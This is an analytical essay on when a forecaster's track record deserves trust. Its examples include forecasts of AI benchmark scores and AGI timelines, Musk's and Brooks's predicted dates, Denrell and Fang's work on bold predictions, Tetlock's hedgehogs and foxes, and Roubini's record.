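The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although every test score rose substantially during the year. Participants were less surprised by FrontierMath than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the top score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The same model had raised the SWE-bench score to nearly 72%.

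The least accurate forecast of a test score was for Cybench, which was off by 20 percentage points. Some participants had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on it, because a system that wins hacking contests looks dangerous. Knowing how quickly the systems were improving didn't help predict how the companies would behave.

Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions provide little evidence of poor judgement, but the result contrasts with the participants' accuracy on test scores. A fourth question, about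 persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped the category.

Many participants forecast revenue by assuming it would keep doubling or tripling each year. Part of their error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The correct figure was around $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

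The survey's forecasts look more accurate than the 2022 tournament's, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the participants' knowledge of AI. They were forecasting one year ahead rather than two or three, and after ChatGPT's release rather than before it. Epoch AI also scored the median of hundreds of answers, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual answers, so any one participant may not have done as well.

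Two individual results are suggestive. Peter Wildeford, whom Epoch AI calls a regular top forecaster, came 14th out of 421, as one would expect if general skill carried over. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. But Epoch AI singled out these two because readers would know them, so their results can't show how experienced forecasters did on average.

Participants who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with those who gave later dates doing slightly better by a margin that could be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run results did not favour one view of the more distant future.

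### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In the fourth round, held from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

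The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented below the article that the set contained only 15, so 14% meant about two solved and 33% meant five. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. A difference of only three solved problems separated a good forecast from a bad one. Even so, the error was in the usual direction, and under the panel's rules the final score for 2026 can't fall below 33%.

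The median also doesn't show how much the superforecasters on the panel differed. A quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. When the question is settled, some of the people with records in geopolitics may prove closer than most of the AI experts.

The panel's forecast for mathematics will be hard to grade for timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. If AI substantially helped to solve one in 2030, the 60% forecast would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, the same as if the solution had appeared in December 2040. To find out whether the experts had expected the solution too late, a grader would also need their probabilities for earlier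 years.

The panel's longest forecasts cannot be checked this way. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters usually expect slower progress than the experts, but here they expected faster progress. The panel's low guess for a programming test is only weak evidence that these dates are too late, because people can misjudge how AI will do on a test without misjudging how much the test matters.

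In February 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post gave a different account from its full report. Superforecasters know forecasting better than almost any other subject the panel is asked about, but they also have a stake in the answer, which they did not have in most of the questions that earned them their reputation.

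### Building rockets and dating them

Musk's admirers sometimes answer complaints about his predicted dates for self-driving cars by pointing to SpaceX. The company's achievement is real. Brooks calculates that launches of its Falcon 9 grew by 38% a year for eight years, and no other modern rocket comes close to its record. About half of the launches were for SpaceX itself, mostly to put up satellites for its internet service. All 11 launches of the larger Falcon Heavy, which has three boosters strapped together, had also succeeded by January 2026.

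SpaceX's hundreds of Falcon 9 launches show that it can build rockets and fly them reliably. This record would support Musk's predicted dates only if a company were more likely to achieve it when its chief executive predicts dates accurately. SpaceX could have launched that many rockets whether or not Musk's dates were accurate.

Musk's dates for rockets have to be judged separately. When he announced the Falcon Heavy in April 2011, he expected it to fly in 2013, which was at most 32 months away. It first flew in February 2018, after 82 months, or 2.6 times as long. That is close to the multiple of about three for the two self-driving forecasts that Tesla has more or less fulfilled. In September 2017 he told a space congress in Adelaide that he aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022, though he called the date aspirational. None landed that year, and the rocket meant to carry them, now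 called Starship, had not reached orbit by January 2026.

These are two famous promises, and a complete list might look better, just as Musk's forecasts about Tesla's factories looked better than those about autonomy. But Brooks made several of his 2018 spaceflight forecasts in response to Musk's announcements, and describes his own as much more measured. Events have so far been slower than even Brooks expected, and where his dates were too early, Musk's earlier dates for the same events were further off.

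SpaceX's engineering success is better evidence about whether a late project will arrive at all, but it doesn't help predict the year. The Falcon Heavy was years late and then worked every time. On whether Starship will ever reach Mars, SpaceX can reasonably be given more credit than a company that has never flown anything. Its record counts for less on driverless cars, where the obstacles include pedestrians, unusual road layouts and regulators in every city.

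### The forecast Brooks left out

In 2018, Brooks nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin would be down to $200. The price had been about $1,000 at the start of 2017, and on the day before he published his predictions it opened at about $12,900 and rose above $14,300. He thought this was pure speculation, but he left the forecast out because he had no experience of pricing cryptocurrencies. He reasoned that since the current price made no sense to him, a future one might not either. Eight years later he listed the unpublished forecast under "What I Nearly Got Wrong".

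This was good judgement rather than general modesty about the future, since he was confident enough to publish dozens of other dates that day. He had noticed that someone can be sure a price is absurd without knowing when it will fall. The same distinction applies to his forecasts about cars. He was right that the industry's dates were absurd, but he still misjudged when passengers would be able to choose where to go.

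A grader can't give Brooks credit for leaving out that forecast, though, because an omitted forecast has no score and readers know about this one only from him. Giving forecasters credit for bad predictions they almost made would also improve everyone's record.

The limits of his field are also unclear. Brooks has worked on AI and robotics since 1976, but his 2018 list also covered electric cars and spaceflight, and his 2025 list began with quantum computers. He tells himself to predict only in fields where he knows something, which is a looser rule than staying within his profession. His results don't show that the looser rule failed. Two of his four testable "by" dates for spaceflight were right, and he made his largest error on cars, which are much closer to robotics.

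### When to let a record carry over

A record is most useful when the new forecast has a similar horizon, addresses a similar kind of question, and concerns a field where forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Horizon matters because forecasting three months ahead mostly requires knowing the current state of affairs and how often it changes, while forecasting thirty years ahead requires judging which of today's trends will break. No tournament has tested anyone's ability to make that judgment over thirty years.

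Accuracy can depend more on the kind of question than on the subject. Participants in the 2025 survey predicted test scores well and revenue badly, although both questions were about AI and had the same deadline. Test scores had a ceiling and a published history, while revenue was unbounded and depended on what millions of customers would pay for.

Feedback in the old field let the forecaster correct her mistakes and let readers see the results. She also needs it in the new field, to find out if her habits no longer fit. A superforecaster who expects too little of AI can discover this within a year if she is predicting test scores, but not if she is predicting the year 2100. Luu thought the best predictors combined detailed knowledge of a subject with a habit of studying their own errors. A good record in another field is evidence of that habit, but not of knowledge of the new subject.

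| Good record in | New forecast | What they share | Does the record carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics, months ahead | Geopolitics, next season | Horizon, kind of question and feedback | Largely |
| Geopolitics, months ahead | AI test scores, two or three years ahead | Feedback, but slower | Little sign of it in 2022 |
| AI test scores, one year ahead | AI test scores, the following year | Horizon, kind of question and feedback | Probably |
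| AI test scores, one year ahead | AI revenue, one year ahead | Horizon and feedback | Not for the median forecast in 2025 |
| Short-run questions on several subjects | Extinction risk by 2100 | Some of the subjects | No sign of it |
| Building rockets | Dates for driverless cars | Very little | No |

A good record carries over less when forecasting skill in the two fields is less correlated. If the correlation between skill in geopolitics and skill in AI were 0.2 instead of 0.70, readers should expect a tournament forecaster two standard deviations above average in geopolitics to be only 0.4 above average in AI, and many people with no reputation would do better. Nobody has measured that correlation well, so a superforecaster's first predictions about AI deserve at most a little extra trust. Once she has answered a few dozen AI questions with one-year deadlines, readers can judge her by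 those answers.

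## Why can fame or one great success mislead?

Few readers see a forecaster's answers to a few dozen questions. They usually hear of a forecaster because he is famous or was once right about something that surprised everyone else. But a large enough crowd of guessers will include a few people with impressive records by chance.

Suppose 1,000 people each predict five events by guessing at random, and each event has a 50% chance of happening. Each person has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 31 people will. If journalists interview only those people, readers will see only perfect records and won't hear about the other 969 or so.

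If ten skilled forecasters, who are right 80% of the time, join the guessers, about three of them will also get all five right. A perfect record raises the chance that someone is skilled from 1% to about 10%, but about nine in ten people with one are still guessers. New predictions can help separate the two groups. If everyone with a perfect record makes twenty more, a guesser has a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right and a skilled forecaster has a 91% chance. About five people will reach 14, and about three of them will be skilled. The first five predictions can't count in this test because everyone taking it got them right.

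In an account on the website of the public radio station WBAA (2012), a reporter recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis it became popular to search the past for gloomy predictions that had come true. Days before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, he had interviewed the Marxist economist Richard Wolff, who warned of a deep crisis. The reporter did not bother to ask other economists about the warning because Wolff was a Marxist.

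If we start from a disaster and look for people who predicted it, we favour those who predict disasters most often. The economist Steve Levitt told the Freakonomics podcast that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked about those two years a lot, and he had to remind her of the 13 when she was wrong. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If graders look only at the years in which a disaster happened, forecasters do best by predicting one every year.

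### When a correct bold call is a bad sign

The management researchers Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare and most hints of them are weak, so a forecaster who weighs each hint against the base rate will seldom predict one. A forecaster who overreacts to hints will predict many and be wrong about most of them, but is more likely than the careful forecaster to have predicted an extreme event that does happen.

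Suppose, for example, that crashes happen in five years out of 100, and that a warning sign appears before three of them but also in 19 of the 95 quiet years. A crash follows the sign only 3 times in 22, or 14% of the time, so "no crash" is still the better yes-or-no forecast when the sign appears.

| | Predicts a crash at every sign | Never predicts a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
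| False alarms | 19 | 0 |
| Years wrong | 21 | 5 |

Anyone looking for someone who predicted a crash will find only the first forecaster, who is wrong four times as often as the other. That count treats all errors as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. Someone who loses more than about six times as much from a missed crash as from a false alarm would do better to follow the first forecaster.

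Two laboratory experiments by Denrell and Fang produced results consistent with their model. Denrell (2013) discussed the laboratory work and a study of professional forecasters in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a Harvard Business Review interview. According to the magazine's summary, people remembered the hits of participants who made wild but successful bets, although those participants were on average the worst predictors.

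The professionals were about 50 economists whom the Wall Street Journal asked every six months to forecast figures such as inflation, unemployment and national output. Denrell and Fang used the seven surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, they defined an extreme outcome as one at least 20% above or below the average forecast, and compared each economist's success at predicting those outcomes with their overall accuracy.

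Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The one with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record of all. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

Sung Won Sohn, who ran a bank holding company, came first in the survey for 2005. He had visited a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, decided that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation. Those forecasts were right, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

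These results come from one panel over three years, and the "extreme" forecasts were fairly mild. If the average forecast for inflation was 2.5%, a forecast of 3% counted as extreme. The United States had no recession in those years, so the survey could not test whether anyone could predict one. The result may not apply to people who foresee a financial crisis or a breakthrough in AI.

The survey also can't show why some economists strayed so far from the average. They may have overreacted to what they saw, as the model assumes, or exaggerated on purpose. Denrell said he chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), a study of the same panel, cites research suggesting that professionals may gain from being more extreme than accuracy would justify. *Evaluating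 the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal’s Panel* (Houck) describes a finding by Lamont that, in many instances, forecasters moved further from the consensus as they became older and more established. A few strange forecasts may do less harm to someone with a secure reputation.

Halperin and Mazlish provide some indirect support from a much larger dataset. They examined average economic forecasts in 89 countries, some going back to 1989, and found that unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low. That fits the idea that forecasters overreact, but averages can't show whether the individuals with the most famous successes overreacted most.

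### Are famous experts less accurate?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much bigger study of expert forecasts, mostly about politics, with two rounds of data collection that began in 1988 and 1992. According to UnHerd (2019), 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience gave 82,361 probability estimates. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, counts about 28,000 predictions. The totals are compatible because questions usually had three possible answers, and the experts gave a probability for each. A typical question was whether a country's governing party would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election.

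Someone who knew nothing could give each of the three possible answers a 33% chance, and Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, notes that the experts barely beat that. Tetlock found no useful difference between experts with more or less experience, or between left and right, but how they thought did matter. He called people who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and people who drew on many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs called things certain or impossible more often than foxes, who were readier to say "maybe".

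*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of Tetlock's book on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the scores relative to the average expert. Higher is better.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's past | 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.070 |

In Tetlock's study, foxes did better than hedgehogs but worse than cautious extrapolation. Foxes did better in their own fields than outside them, but hedgehogs did worse, perhaps because expertise gave them more ways to defend their big idea. This is a reason to be cautious about AI specialists who derive every date from a single trend, though Tetlock did not test forecasts about technology.

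In the study reported in *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), better-known experts were less accurate, but the relationship was mild. None of the correlations in that part of the study, which covered experts' backgrounds and accomplishments, was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than Gardner's wording suggests when he writes that the more famous an expert is, the less accurate he is. The study found a clearer link between fame and how experts reasoned. Those who argued on both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28), though the second correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Tetlock thought the cause ran both ways, since reporters like quoting confident people and confident people like being quoted.

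Fame is therefore a poor reason to trust a forecaster, but these results don't make it a good reason to dismiss one.

The economist John Cochrane offered a limited defence of hedgehogs, arguing that an economy is too complicated for anyone to track every influence, so a few simple principles are the best guide to policy. He may be right about policy, where the question is often which way a tax or subsidy will push people. But when a technology will arrive also depends on everything else that might speed it up or delay it. The economist Robin Hanson replied in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) that hedgehogs could keep claiming to be accurate because nobody tested them in public. Even Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity, so readers can't look up how any famous participant did.

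### Why bold forecasts pay

A forecaster who expects next year to be much like this one rarely gets on television, and nobody congratulates him if he is right. Levitt points out that people who make a wild prediction that comes true have a strong incentive to keep mentioning it, while nobody gains much by compiling their misses. The second point is less true of very famous people. Many critics track Musk's missed dates, and journalists still bring up Hinton's remark about radiologists.

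Competition among forecasters also rewards exaggeration. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance. If one says 100% while the rest say 70%, he has a 70% chance of beating them all instead of tying, even though his expected Brier score gets worse. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler found in a 2007 paper, which LeCompte summarises in *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, that forecasters who want to beat their rivals will rationally state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

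Lichtendahl and Winkler suggest that readers move such probabilities towards 50%. That works for an event that could easily go either way. For a rare event, it is better to move them towards the base rate, because moving an honestly reported 5% towards 50% would make it less accurate.

Prizes strengthen the incentive to stand out. Fang has warned that "forecaster of the year" awards could go to a procession of cranks, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Other forecasters have a reason to conform. Levitt notes that pension fund managers often prefer to predict what everyone else predicts, because nobody can blame them much if they are all wrong together. A consensus of fifty such people may therefore contain far fewer than fifty independent opinions.

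Other forecasters sound bold while taking little risk of being proved wrong. Tetlock's example is the word "could", which people take to mean anything from a 1% to a 60% chance. A speaker who says AI could replace most office workers by 2030 will get the same headline as one who says it will.

Buyers of forecasts do little to correct any of this. Gardner and Tetlock complain that companies and governments spend heavily on forecasts but hardly ever check them. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Hanson suspects that many buyers care more about being associated with a prestigious expert than about accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who found during the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning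 purposes".

Selected examples may mislead people even when they know about the selection. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples influenced their bets even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

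### When a lone voice deserves credit

Denrell went too far, even on his own theory, when he told the Harvard Business Review that we can learn nothing at all about a predictor's competence from a successful bold prediction. In the invented example, a crash followed 14% of the first forecaster's warnings but came in fewer than 3% of the years when he gave none. His warnings are useful to a reader who takes each to mean a 14% chance of a crash. Levitt's mother gave a warning every year, so hers are not useful.

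A forecaster who never departs from the consensus isn't much use either, however good his scores are. The economists closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate in Denrell and Fang's data, but anyone can match the average forecast by waiting to copy it. A forecaster who did that would score zero on Karvetski and colleagues' comparison with the crowd.

A correct minority call is better evidence when it was precise. If an event is certain to happen in the next ten years, a person who predicts it "within ten years" can't miss, while a person who picks one of those years at random has a 10% chance of being right. The call also counts for more if it came before others had the same evidence, and if the forecaster explained how the event would come about. If someone predicts a recession because house prices will fall and lenders will then fail, readers can also judge the forecaster by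 whether prices fell and lenders failed.

But an explanation alone is not enough. Sohn had one, and it was about jeans.

The best check is to count all of a person's bold predictions, including the forgotten ones. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being right by luck, independent of the others.

| Forecaster | Bold calls | Correct | Chance that a guesser does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 58% |
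| B | 10 | 4 | 1.3% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10% |

A magazine profile that mentioned only the successes would make A and B look equally gifted, although A did no better than chance and B probably has some skill. C's single success is too little evidence to tell whether C has any. How strongly B's record suggests skill also depends on how the reader found him. If 1,000 people each made ten bold calls by guessing, about 13 would do as well as B. If a journalist picked B from a group that size because of his record, his next ten calls would be better evidence of skill than his first ten.

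A complete list of predictions is easiest to get when the forecaster published many of them together, as Brooks did in 2018. Readers of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario can likewise count its mistake about Diplomacy alongside its successes. For most public figures, somebody has to compile the list, and who compiles it can affect which predictions it includes.

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, shows the difficulty. In 2006 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust, a surge in oil prices and a nasty recession. Few economists agreed, and he was right. His warning was early and specific, and it identified housing as a cause, so it is some evidence that he understood the economy better than his colleagues did. His later forecasts were less successful. Keohane lists three:

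| Said | Roubini's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Hundreds of hedge funds on the verge of failure, and markets closed for a week or two | Did not happen |
| January 2009 | Oil stays below $40 a barrel all year | Almost $80 at the end of the year |
| March 2009 | The S&P 500 share index falls below 600 that year | Closed the year above 1,115 |

Three misses can't establish Keohane's conclusion that Roubini's foresight may be no better than the average person's. All three forecasts date from a six-month period, and all would have come true if the panic had grown worse, so they may amount to one mistake about how long it would last. Keohane also chose them to make a point. Roubini's website is selective in the opposite direction, listing crises he says he understood or foresaw, including those in Europe in 1992 and Asia in 1997.

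A fair list would also include Roubini's forecasts that nothing terrible would happen. In August 2024, when falling share prices had investors worrying about a downturn, he dismissed their fears and joked that markets had predicted ten of the last three recessions (Fortune, 2024). Unlike Levitt's mother, he doesn't predict a crash every time, so a warning from him carries some information. How much depends on how many other warnings he has given, which a reader couldn't learn from Keohane's list or Roubini's own.
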